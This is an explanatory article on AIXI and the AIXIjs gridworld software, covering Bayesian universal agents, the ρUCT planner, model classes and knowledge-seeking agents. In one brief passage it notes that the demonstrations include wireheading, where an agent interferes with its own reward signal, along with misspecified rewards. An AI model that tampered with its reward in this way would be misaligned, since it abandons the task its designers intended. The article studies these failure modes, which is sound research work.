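# Toy implementations of universal agents: what AIXIjs and similar gridworld experiments show about safety

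## Universal agents and why small versions of them are built

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. A program acts, receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on strong assumptions about the agent's environment. A universal agent is a mathematical model that drops nearly all of these assumptions. It must, by definition, learn and act well in a very broad class of environments, such as every environment that a computer program could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, because its definition includes quantities that no computer can calculate. For about fifteen years, most of what researchers knew about AIXI and related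 agents came from proofs.

In 2016 John Aslanides, a master's student at the Australian National University, wrote AIXIjs, a program that runs small approximations of AIXI and several of its variants in a web browser. The agents move around grid mazes, usually ten tiles by ten. AIXI itself is meant for every computable world, so judging what the mazes can teach about it requires knowing how it is defined and how much of that definition the small versions keep.

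### The agent and its environment

In the formal setting, the agent and the environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, is the history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and latest action. The product of these probabilities over every step of a history is the probability of that history. In *AIXIJS*, the thesis that accompanies the software, Aslanides (2016) points out that this setup is dualistic, since the agent is outside the environment and exchanges symbols with it, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on.

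The agent's aim is reward over its whole future, and a plain sum of infinitely many rewards usually grows without limit. So the theory multiplies each future reward $r_k$ by a weight $\gamma_k$, with the weights shrinking fast enough that their total is finite. The value of a policy after history $h$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right],$$

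that is, the weighted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, averaged over everything that could follow $h$ when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\nu$. The usual choice is geometric discounting, where each further step of delay multiplies the weight by a constant. With a constant of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The effective horizon is the distance an agent must look ahead to take in all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. At 0.99, covering 95% of it takes 299 steps.

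Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process. The agent observes the current state, which together with its action determines the probabilities of what comes next, so it can ignore the past. Many results also require the process to be ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can always return to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Universal agents can't rely on either assumption. Their environments may be partially observable, meaning that the true state is hidden and different states can produce the same observation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses an extreme case, a four-by-four grid that looks identical from every cell and gives a reward only in the bottom right corner. An agent that has moved right several times without a reward has reason to try moving down, but it can work this out only from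 its history.

Universal agents may also meet traps, which are low-reward states that the agent can never leave. Learning by trial and error depends on being able to recover from errors. In an environment with traps, a single uninformed action can leave the agent with little reward from then on, which makes it hard even to define good performance.

### From AIμ to AIXI

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment, $\mu$. It has nothing to learn and only has to plan, by choosing the policy with the highest value $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$. This informed agent is AIμ. It finds the best action by averaging over the percepts that might follow each action, assuming it will take the best next action after each percept, and so on into the future. Researchers call this calculation expectimax. AIμ is useless as a model of learning, but it provides a benchmark for agents that have to learn.

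An agent that does not know $\mu$ starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, a set of candidate environments, and attaches to each candidate $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$ that expresses how probable it takes that candidate to be. The starting weights are the prior. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture $\xi$, an average of what all the candidates predict:

$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e).$$

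Here $\nu(e)$ is the probability that candidate $\nu$ gave to percept $e$, given the history and the latest action. When $e$ arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every weight:

$$w(\nu)\leftarrow w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

Suppose an agent faces a lever that either pays out three times in four or never pays, and gives each possibility a weight of one half. The agent pulls and gets nothing. That outcome had a probability of 0.25 under the paying hypothesis and 1 under the other, so its probability under the mixture was 0.625. The weight of the paying hypothesis falls to 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.625, or 0.2. A second empty pull lowers it to about 0.06. But if the lever then pays once, the weight of the never-paying hypothesis drops to zero, because a payout had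 zero probability under that hypothesis. No later evidence can raise a weight of zero, so these agents begin with a positive weight on every candidate. Aslanides names one strong assumption behind the construction, that the true environment is in the class.

The mixture $\xi$ assigns probabilities to percepts given histories, so it is itself an environment in the formal sense. The agent can therefore plan in $\xi$ exactly as AIμ plans in $\mu$, and the agent that does so is AIξ, the Bayes-optimal agent. AIξ does some exploration without a separate mechanism for it, because its plans take its own future updates into account. It values information only for the extra reward the information is expected to bring, so how much it explores depends on what its prior leads it to expect from exploring.

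AIXI is AIξ with the broadest class and a particular prior. The class contains all computable environments, and the prior weight of each is

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that needs ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nothing computable is ruled out, and simple worlds get a head start.

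The mixture predicts very well. Veness and colleagues reproduce a bound of Hutter's on its expected squared prediction error. In a computable environment, this error summed over all time is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, whatever actions the agent takes, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. AIXI's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value, but its estimates for policies it never tries may stay wrong forever.

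### What counts as doing well in an unknown environment

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that it is not obvious what optimality should mean for an agent that does not know its environment in advance. Such an agent cannot be expected to match AIμ from its first move. Setting a deadline does not help, because for any deadline, the class contains environments that take longer to learn. AIξ is optimal with respect to its own mixture, but that is not enough, because a bad prior produces a bad mixture.

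The theory's answer is to look at the limit. Write $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$ for the best value that any policy could achieve in the true environment from history $h$. An agent with policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal if the gap

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$$

goes to zero as the history grows, for every environment in the class. Both terms start from the history that the agent itself produced. The comparison is with the best that anyone could do from its present situation, and rewards it has already missed do not count against it.

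Since the history is random, "goes to zero" can mean several things, and the literature keeps three versions apart:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1. In practically every run there comes a point after which the agent never again falls short by more than any margin one cares to name.
- Under weak asymptotic optimality it is the running average of the gap, over all steps so far, that goes to zero with probability 1. Lapses may recur for ever, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.
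- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step $t$, averaged over all the histories that could have occurred by then, to go to zero. An individual run may still lapse at a very late date, but the chance that it is lapsing at any given step shrinks away.

The strong version implies the other two when rewards are bounded. Leike and colleagues note that no deterministic policy can achieve it in general environments, because the agent would have to keep exploring forever, for long stretches at a time. They prove that an agent that acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time achieves the in-mean version. The terms are easy to confuse. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) introduces weak optimality with the words "in mean" but then gives the running-average formula. AIXI has none of the three properties, a result that goes back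 to Laurent Orseau in 2010.

Aslanides advises skepticism about asymptotic optimality because environments can contain traps. Once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the gap between its policy and the best one is zero and the agent counts as optimal. In an uncertain environment that may contain traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into them. This makes the standard awkward for safety, since an agent must be reckless to meet it in environments where caution matters. The standard also sets no limit on how long an agent takes to learn, so a policy that wastes its first billion steps can satisfy all three definitions.

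### What a runnable version has to replace

Two parts of AIXI prevent it from being run, and the first is learning. The class of computable environments is infinite, and no algorithm computes $K$, because certifying that a program is the shortest would require knowing which shorter programs halt. Veness and colleagues call AIXI "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a procedure can approach AIXI's choice of action but can never determine whether it has reached it.

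The other part is the planning, which would be infeasible even if someone supplied the weights. Exact expectimax has to examine every combination of action and percept at every step of lookahead, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions and ten possible percepts has 50 combinations per step, which makes more than 15 billion sequences at six steps and nearly $10^{17}$ at ten.

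AIXIjs makes learning tractable by shrinking the class of environments the agent considers. Instead of all computable environments, the agent gets a short list, such as one copy of the same maze for each tile where the reward might be. AIXIjs also mostly drops the simplicity prior, and in the main experiments every candidate starts with equal weight. To reduce the computation planning requires, it uses ρUCT, a search that samples possible futures from the agent's model up to a fixed horizon and devotes most of its samples to the promising ones. The update rule is unchanged, and the agent computes it exactly, which takes a hundred multiplications and divisions for a list of a hundred candidates.

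The substitution in planning seems the more drastic of the two. In their standard set-up, Aslanides and colleagues discount at 0.99 per step and plan six steps ahead. Those six steps carry just under 6% of the total discount weight, and covering 95% would take 299 steps. The agents are therefore very short-sighted by the standard of their own definitions, and Aslanides and colleagues describe the resulting policies as suboptimal and highly random. AIμ, the benchmark in these experiments, has to plan with the same search, so it is also an approximation. The short list used for learning removes a real difficulty too, because whoever writes the list can make sure that the true maze is on it.

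A theorem about AIXI does not automatically hold for a small program that approximates it. But running the program shows how it behaves in finite time, where the theorems are least informative. Such experiments were rare before 2016. Researchers had responded to AIXI's failings by proposing variants, including agents that seek information instead of reward, agents that explore in bursts and agents that commit to a single hypothesis. They had studied these variants almost entirely by proving what happens in the limit. AIXI itself had seen a little practical use, including a brute-force run in repeated two-by-two matrix games that Veness and colleagues mention.

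MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues published in a journal in 2011, was the one substantial experimental predecessor. It combined ρUCT with a mixture of Markov models that predict from a limited stretch of recent history. Given enough experience and search, it came close to optimal play on eight small problems, such as noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker, and played a passable game of partially observable Pac-Man. Veness and colleagues had to add random exploratory moves by hand, because the longest planning horizon they could compute was too short for the Bayesian calculation to produce enough exploration by itself.

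Aslanides and colleagues describe their experiments as the first on any of the variants. They stress that these algorithms are models of rational behaviour and were never meant to be efficient, so the goal was not a high score in a maze. Aslanides wanted an introduction for newcomers, a way for theorists to demonstrate their results, a test bed for small experiments and a reference implementation that others could check and extend.

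The demonstrations centre on particular behaviours, many of them failures. In some, an agent gets stuck on a source of random noise, or its prior keeps it from ever looking for the evidence that would correct its beliefs. Others show agents committing to one hypothesis for too long, exploring only on a schedule, or changing course when someone changes the planner or the discounting. Some show wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal stands for. Later experiments with the same software added rewards that inaccurately reflect how well the agent is doing.

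## How AIXIjs runs these agents in a browser

Aslanides worked on AIXIjs from March to October 2016. His supervisors were Marcus Hutter and Jan Leike, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Sean Lamont, a second-year undergraduate, wrote many of the visualisations. The program has about 6,000 lines of JavaScript and takes up less than two megabytes, including its fonts, images and libraries.

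AIXIjs is a web page that runs its simulations on the visitor's own computer, so that newcomers do not have to install anything. The visitor picks a demonstration, changes the settings if they like and presses Run. During the simulation, graphs show the agent's average reward, the information it has gained and the share of the maze it has explored. Afterwards the visitor can replay the agent's walk, with its beliefs drawn on the maze as coloured tiles.

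AIXIjs keeps its agents, environments, models and planners in separate modules so that researchers can take the code apart. The other Bayesian agents inherit their code from AIξ, and some differ from it by a single line. Replacing the line that reads the reward with one that measures what the agent has learned turns AIξ into a knowledge-seeking agent, which gets its utility from information instead of reward.

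Each round of percept and action in a simulation is one cycle. The candidate environments in the agent's model are the same kind of software object as the real environment. They can all accept an action, produce a percept and give the probability of any percept. They can also save their state and restore it after the agent tries out imaginary actions.

### The gridworld

Most of the demonstrations take place in a square maze with four types of tile. The agent can walk over empty tiles but not through walls. A dispenser gives a large reward with a fixed probability θ and otherwise behaves like an empty tile. A trap holds the agent forever and penalizes it on every cycle. Aslanides and colleagues describe a version without traps, in which the agent gets −1 for walking over an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall and +100 when a dispenser gives its reward.

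The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stand still. It observes four bits, each showing whether the neighbouring tile in one direction is a wall. The edges of the grid count as walls. Four bits allow only 16 different observations for up to a hundred tiles, so many tiles look the same. A dispenser also looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find one only by standing on it and waiting for a reward.

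In the standard maze, movement and wall readings are predictable, and only the payouts are random. With one dispenser, the best policy is to walk to it and stay there. At θ = 0.75, staying there earns an average of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1 = 74.75 points per cycle, while an agent that never finds the dispenser scores below zero. A graph of average reward in this maze therefore mostly shows how soon the agent found the dispenser and whether it stayed.

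When a demonstration needs a new maze, the program picks each tile's type at random, strongly favouring empty tiles and, to a lesser degree, walls. It then checks that a path leads from the agent's starting tile, in the top left corner, to the dispenser that gives rewards most often. AIXIjs also includes a few simpler environments, such as slot-machine problems and a chain of states that tests how far ahead an agent plans.

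### What the agent knows about the maze

Aslanides wanted a model class that would let agents learn a maze within about a hundred cycles. This ruled out the mixture of Markov models used in MC-AIXI-CTW, which is very flexible but would take too long to learn.

He also considered listing every possible maze. Even with only two types of tile, a six-by-six grid has $2^{36}$ layouts, or about 70 billion. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, so it could not store even one bit per layout. A ten-by-ten grid has $2^{100}$ layouts, roughly a million trillion trillion. Keeping a random sample did not help much. The demonstrations were slow, and they were dull because the agent could rule out so many layouts at once.

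AIXIjs makes the agent uncertain about one feature of the maze and tells it everything else. Aslanides first tried hiding the agent's starting position, but the agent worked out where it was within a few cycles and then had no reason to explore. Hiding the dispenser's location worked better. The resulting model class, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, contains one copy of the maze for each tile that is not a wall, with the dispenser on that tile. The agent knows the layout, that there is exactly one dispenser, and how often it gives reward, but has to find out where it is.

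Suppose four tiles remain possible, each with a probability of 1/4, and θ is 0.75. The agent stands on one of them, tile A, for a cycle and gets no reward. If the dispenser were on A, this would have happened with probability 0.25. If it were on any of the other three, it would have happened for certain. The probability of the outcome under the mixture was therefore

$$\xi(e)=\tfrac14\times 0.25+\tfrac34\times 1=0.8125.$$

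Bayes' rule lowers the weight of A to 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.8125, or about 0.077, and raises each of the others to 0.25 / 0.8125, or about 0.308. A second empty cycle lowers A to about 0.020. Its weight never reaches zero, because a dispenser can always go another cycle without paying out. But a payout on A has zero probability under the other three hypotheses, so one reward there would raise A's weight to 1.

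These weights also explain why the agent leaves A after receiving no reward there. Its expected reward is now about 4.8 points for another cycle on A, compared with about 22 for moving to another candidate on an adjacent tile.

$\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ has two obvious limits. The agent is given the layout, which removes much of the point of having a maze. The number of hypotheses also grows quickly with the number of dispensers. With 60 open tiles, there are 60 hypotheses for one dispenser and 34,220 for three.

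The other model class, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, starts with an unknown maze and treats every tile independently. For each tile it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to a set of counts, one for each type of tile. The probability of a type is its share of the total count. A tile that the agent has never been near has no counts, and the model treats all four types as equally likely. One look from a neighbouring tile is enough to establish whether it is a wall. If it is not, the model gives "empty" and "dispenser" a count of one each, so both have a probability of one half. Each unrewarded visit then adds one to the count for "empty", and after $n$ such visits

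$$\Pr(\text{empty})=\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

That is 2/3 after one visit and 11/12 after ten. The agent approaches certainty but never reaches it, so it always has a little more to learn.

The agent is certain about walls after one look, which is a deliberate simplification. If it were unsure whether the next tile was a wall, it would also be unsure whether its last move had succeeded, and it would gradually become less certain of its own position. Mapping a place while tracking one's position in it is a hard problem in robotics, and Aslanides judged it far too difficult for the demonstration.

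$\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ treats the tiles as independent, so an agent that finds a dispenser learns nothing about the rest of the maze and still thinks there may be dispensers elsewhere. Under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, the first reward ends all learning. AIξ therefore explores more with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$.

Whether AIξ also earns more reward with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ is unclear. In his thesis, Aslanides reported that it did considerably worse, and explained that an agent that knows less has a harder maze to learn. A year later, Aslanides and colleagues reported that it did significantly better, and explained that an agent with more to learn is less likely to settle too early. Both explanations are plausible, and the later paper does not discuss the reversal. The two sets of runs may have used different planner settings, but no experiment isolates the cause.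 Because the reward results conflict, the effect on exploration is the more reliable finding.

$\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ can also handle larger mazes, since the computation per update does not grow with the grid. Aslanides and colleagues show AIξ in a twenty-by-twenty maze that was too large for $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$. The agent explored much of the maze but missed the most profitable dispenser and settled for a worse one. However, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ has no explicit list of weighted candidates, so Thompson sampling, which draws one candidate from such a list, cannot use it in AIXIjs.

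### Choosing an action with ρUCT

Once the agent has updated its beliefs, it has to decide what to do. AIXIjs uses ρUCT, the search algorithm that Veness and colleagues introduced for MC-AIXI-CTW. The ρ stands for whatever model the agent plans with, which may be the true environment, the mixture or a single candidate. ρUCT builds a tree from its simulated futures, in which the agent's actions alternate with percepts. One simulation goes as follows:

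1. The search starts from the agent's actual history and current beliefs.
2. It picks an action. If some actions are still untried at this point in the tree, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise it uses the selection formula given below.
3. The model produces a percept. When the agent plans with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, the program draws one candidate maze according to the current weights and takes the percept from that maze. It then updates the simulated beliefs, just as the agent would after a real percept.
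4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a history it has not visited before. From there it takes random actions until it reaches the planning horizon.
5. It adds up the simulated rewards, updates the average for every history along the path and restores the model to its original state.

After a fixed number of simulations, usually 600, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The selection formula in step 2 is

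$$a=\arg\max_{a}\left(\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right).$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far from taking action $a$ after history $h$. The planning horizon is $m$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, so the division puts different problems on a common scale. $T(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, and $T(ha)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there. The second term gives a bonus to rarely tried actions, and the constant $C$ sets its size.

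With rewards between −10 and 100 and a horizon of 6, the divisor is 660. In an example where the search has visited a history 100 times, it has tried moving right 60 times, with an average total reward of 120, and moving down 5 times, with an average of 60. With $C$ = 1 and natural logarithms, moving right scores 0.18 plus a bonus of 0.28, while moving down scores 0.09 plus a bonus of 0.96. The search tries moving down next, despite its lower average, because five simulations are weak evidence. As the search tries moving down more often, the bonus for that move shrinks and the averages have more effect on the choice.

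Aslanides thinks the belief update in step 3 deserves more emphasis than it usually gets. In some simulations, the agent steps onto an unvisited tile and receives a reward. Its simulated beliefs then concentrate on that tile, and the rest of the plan can use this. So the average for stepping onto unvisited tiles includes the benefit of what the agent would learn there.

The algorithm can work with any model that produces percepts, but this generality makes it inefficient. It does not represent locations, so it cannot detect that moving left and then right returns the agent to where it started, and it uses many simulations on plans that go in circles. Six moves with five options each make 15,625 action sequences, before counting the different percepts that might follow, and 600 simulations can cover only a small part of them. The choice of action therefore depends partly on chance, which affects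 many of the results.

If the last percept didn't change the agent's beliefs, AIXIjs keeps the part of the search tree that follows from what happened and reuses it in the next cycle. Otherwise, it starts a new tree, because the old simulations used weights that are now outdated.

### Where the code departs from the definitions

Some shortcuts don't change how an agent behaves. For example, one knowledge-seeking agent's utility is its information gain, which is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its beliefs before a percept minus their entropy afterwards. The earlier entropy is the same for every action the agent is considering, so the program leaves it out, which halves the computation.

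Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior and acts on it for a while before drawing again. BayesExp interrupts AIξ with bursts of information-seeking. In the theory, the time between draws and the length of each burst are both one effective horizon, and the proofs of asymptotic optimality rely on this. AIXIjs instead uses the planning horizon, which is six steps in the standard set-up, far short of the effective horizon. The optimality theorems therefore don't cover the agents as they run in the browser.

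With $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ the program also uses a substitute for entropy, because the exact entropy over all the tiles takes too much computation. It scales the tiles' estimated probabilities of being a dispenser so that they sum to one, then computes the entropy of the result. For example, if there are four open tiles that the agent has seen but not visited, each has a dispenser probability of 1/2, which scales to 1/4, and the entropy is 2 bits. One unrewarded visit lowers that tile's probability to 1/3, and the entropy falls by only about 0.02 bits. In the $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ example, the same unrewarded visit removed about 0.15 bits.

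Aslanides defends the substitute by arguing that the agent quickly learns where the walls are, so the remaining uncertainty is about dispensers. In a maze with one dispenser, the measure also falls to zero as the agent repeatedly visits every tile. With several dispensers it would not reach zero, because the scaled probabilities would stay divided among them even after the agent had learned everything.

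The most arbitrary choice is the maximum reward for the Shannon agent, a knowledge-seeking agent that values improbable percepts. The selection formula in ρUCT requires a maximum reward $\beta$, but the agent's utility for a percept $e$, $-\log_2\xi(e)$, grows without limit as the percept becomes less probable. Aslanides set $\beta$ to 1,000, which corresponds to a percept with a probability of about $10^{-301}$, close to the smallest number JavaScript can represent.

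With a lower bound, one very rare percept could have dominated the search. But the high bound makes the value of ordinary percepts very small. A percept with a probability of 1/4 is worth 2 bits, so six in a row are worth 12, which becomes 0.002 after dividing by 6 × 1,000. With $C$ = 1, the bonus for an action tried in 100 out of 500 simulations is about 0.25, more than a hundred times larger. The search therefore spreads its simulations almost evenly, whatever it finds. Aslanides suspects that this explains some of the Shannon agent's poor results, and he left open how to set the bound better.

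The two other knowledge-seeking agents have utilities with natural limits, so they avoid the problem. The thesis is a better source for the knowledge-seeking agents' formulas than the website's About page, where Aslanides prints the utilities of the Shannon agent and the information-gain agent with their signs reversed. As printed, the formulas would reward the Shannon agent for predictable percepts and the information-gain agent for growing uncertainty.

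### Standard settings and running costs

Unless Aslanides and colleagues state otherwise, their experiments use these settings:

| Setting | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Maze | 10 × 10 tiles, one dispenser |
| Payout probability θ | 0.75 |
| Prior | equal weight on every candidate |
| Planning horizon | 6 steps |
| Simulations per decision | 600 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per step |
| Length of a run | usually 200 cycles |
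| Runs per agent | 50 |

The measure of performance is average reward per cycle for reward-seeking agents and the share of reachable tiles visited for knowledge-seeking agents. The constant $C$ was 1 in the thesis's planning experiments, but the later paper gives $\sqrt2$ as the usual value.

All 50 runs in the thesis use the same maze. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the spread in the graphs reflects only chance in the payouts and the search. It does not show how an agent would do in a different maze. The dispenser in the standard maze is in a corner, so an agent that happened to favour that corner would look better than it is.

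A run of 200 cycles takes about ten seconds on a desktop with a 3 GHz processor, and about half that with the graphs switched off. Fifty runs therefore take between four and nine minutes. Planning takes more than 99% of the time. In the worst case, the computation for one decision is proportional to the product of the horizon, the number of simulations, the number of candidate environments and the number of actions. With a horizon of 6, 600 simulations, 100 candidates and 5 actions, that product is 1.8 million. The program rarely needs more than 200 megabytes of memory.

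Some agents need more computation than others. Thompson sampling plans in one candidate maze at a time, which divides its worst-case computation by the number of candidates. An agent that seeks information gain has to compute the entropy of all its beliefs at every simulated step, which multiplies the computation by the same number.

### The code since 2016

AIXIjs is still available as open-source software in Aslanides's repository, which contains 889 commits (recorded changes) from five contributors. The latest dated notice there, from May 2017, announces the conference paper. The software can repeat an experiment many times and save the results, so other researchers can produce their own graphs. The thesis lists planned additions, including an optimistic version of AIXI and the deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning method based on neural networks. Neither appears in the repository's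 list of agents, though the list includes two simple methods that learn from tables of values. Elliot Catt's fork, a separate copy of Aslanides's code, adds an exploring agent called Inq.

Other programmers have built on MC-AIXI-CTW. jjoller's *Monte-Carlo AIXI approximation* implements it in Java, with a biased coin as the example environment. *mc aixi ctw* (2019), a group project by students at the Australian National University, tests a Python version in a range of games. A more ambitious package, infotheory, combines a Monte Carlo AIXI framework with a choice of predictors, including the neural network RWKV-7, and has its own web demonstration. Its announcement, *Open-source AIT Software*, describes it as a way to compare and combine predictors. The aim of these projects is to test prediction and play, while AIXIjs is unusual in having environments built around particular ways an agent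 can go wrong.

Recent theory has moved away from the kind of planning that takes up nearly all of AIXIjs's running time. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching exhaustively.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further with an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts its return, the discounted total of its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It keeps a weighted set of return-predictors and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, much as AIXI does with environments. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted return or, with a small fixed probability, acts at random. An action's return is known only several steps later, so AIQI adds returns to its history at regular intervals and uses a separate set of predictors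 for each position in the interval.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance. AIXI lacks this property for small margins because it is deterministic. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's predictors is exactly right about the returns that AIQI's own behaviour will produce. This is stronger than the related assumption in AIXIjs that the true maze is on the agent's list, because the correct predictor depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee also report experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, but their main results concern optimality, not safety.

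## Knowledge-seeking agents and the noise tile

A knowledge-seeking agent gets its utility from what it learns about its environment rather than from reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes such an agent as halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. Unlike a reward-seeking agent, it doesn't need a teacher to decide what to reward, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It also never has to choose between exploring and collecting reward from what it already knows.

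The designer still has to choose a numerical measure of learning. AIXIjs includes three agents, all based on Orseau's work, that use different measures. The Square and Shannon agents value percepts that they considered improbable, while the Kullback-Leibler agent values percepts that make it more certain which environment it is in. These goals largely coincide in a world without randomness, but a single random tile in a maze is enough to make them diverge.

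### The three utilities

The Square agent's utility for a percept $e$ is $-\xi(e)$, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability of that percept under the agent's mixture. The utility is −1 for a percept the agent was certain of and close to 0 for one it thought nearly impossible. The Shannon agent's utility is $-\log_2\xi(e)$, which is zero for a certain percept and grows without limit as the percept becomes less probable.

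The two utilities behave alike for likely percepts but differ for rare ones. If a percept's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the Square agent's utility rises by less than 0.01, while the Shannon agent's doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 bits.

The agents' names come from their expected utilities, which are

$$-\sum_e \xi(e)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e).$$

The Shannon agent's expected utility is the Shannon entropy of the next percept. This is largest when the percept is hardest to predict, so the literature calls the agent entropy-seeking.

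The Kullback-Leibler agent's utility is its information gain, the drop in the entropy of its beliefs:

$$u_{\text{KL}}(e)=\text{Ent}(w)-\text{Ent}(w\mid e),\qquad \text{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

A single percept can make this utility negative. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the dispenser is on tile A and gives tile B the other 10%, which is 0.47 bits of entropy. It waits on A for one cycle and gets no reward, though a dispenser there would give one with probability 0.75. The weight of A falls to 69% and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits, so the agent's utility is −0.42. A reward would have confirmed that the dispenser is on A, for a utility of 0.47. The expected utility of waiting is 0.18 bits.

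The expected gain is never negative, as the derivation in Aslanides's thesis makes clear. Written out, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}]=\sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

By Bayes' rule, $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ equals $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$, which simplifies the first term. Each candidate's probabilities $\nu(e)$ sum to one, so the second term can take the same form. Combining them gives

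$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

The last step applies Bayes' rule again. $\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of a candidate $\nu$ are from those of the mixture $\xi$. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The agent therefore expects to learn from an action only if its candidates disagree about what will happen.

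Splitting the logarithm shows how the Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents are related:

$$\text{Ent}(\xi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{Ent}(\nu).$$

The left side is the Shannon agent's expected utility. On the right, the divergence term is the Kullback-Leibler agent's expected utility, which comes from uncertainty about which environment is true. The other term is the average noise within the candidate environments, which would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. The Shannon agent values this noise as much as learning.

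In a deterministic environment, an action has only one possible result, so the noise term is zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that entropy-seeking and information-seeking then coincide. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments. "Optimal" here refers to the agent's own utility, so the result doesn't imply that the agent collects any reward.

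### A random tile and an untested tile

Suppose a tile shows one of $2^k$ pictures at random in every cycle, and the agent knows this. Every candidate environment gives each picture a probability of $2^{-k}$, and so does the mixture. The Shannon agent therefore gets $k$ bits of reward in every cycle it spends on the tile, however long it stays. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets no reward there, because seeing a picture doesn't change the probability of any candidate.

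Suppose there is also an untested tile, which is equally likely to be empty or to hold a dispenser that gives a reward every time. The first visit reveals which it is and gives both agents exactly 1 bit, and later visits give them nothing. The answer to a yes-or-no question can teach an agent at most 1 bit on average, while the random tile with $k$ = 8 gives the Shannon agent 8 bits every cycle. The Square agent also prefers the random tile, where it expects −0.004 per cycle, compared with −0.5 for the visit to the untested one.

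The dispenser in the standard maze gives a reward three-quarters of the time, so visiting it mixes learning with noise. If the Shannon agent assigns a 50% probability to the dispenser being on a tile, it expects about 0.95 bits from a first visit, of which about 0.55 is learning. Once it is certain that the dispenser is there, it still expects 0.81 bits from every further cycle on the tile, all of it noise, so a dispenser acts as a weak noise tile.

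Orseau acknowledged this weakness in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that in other environments it might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever.

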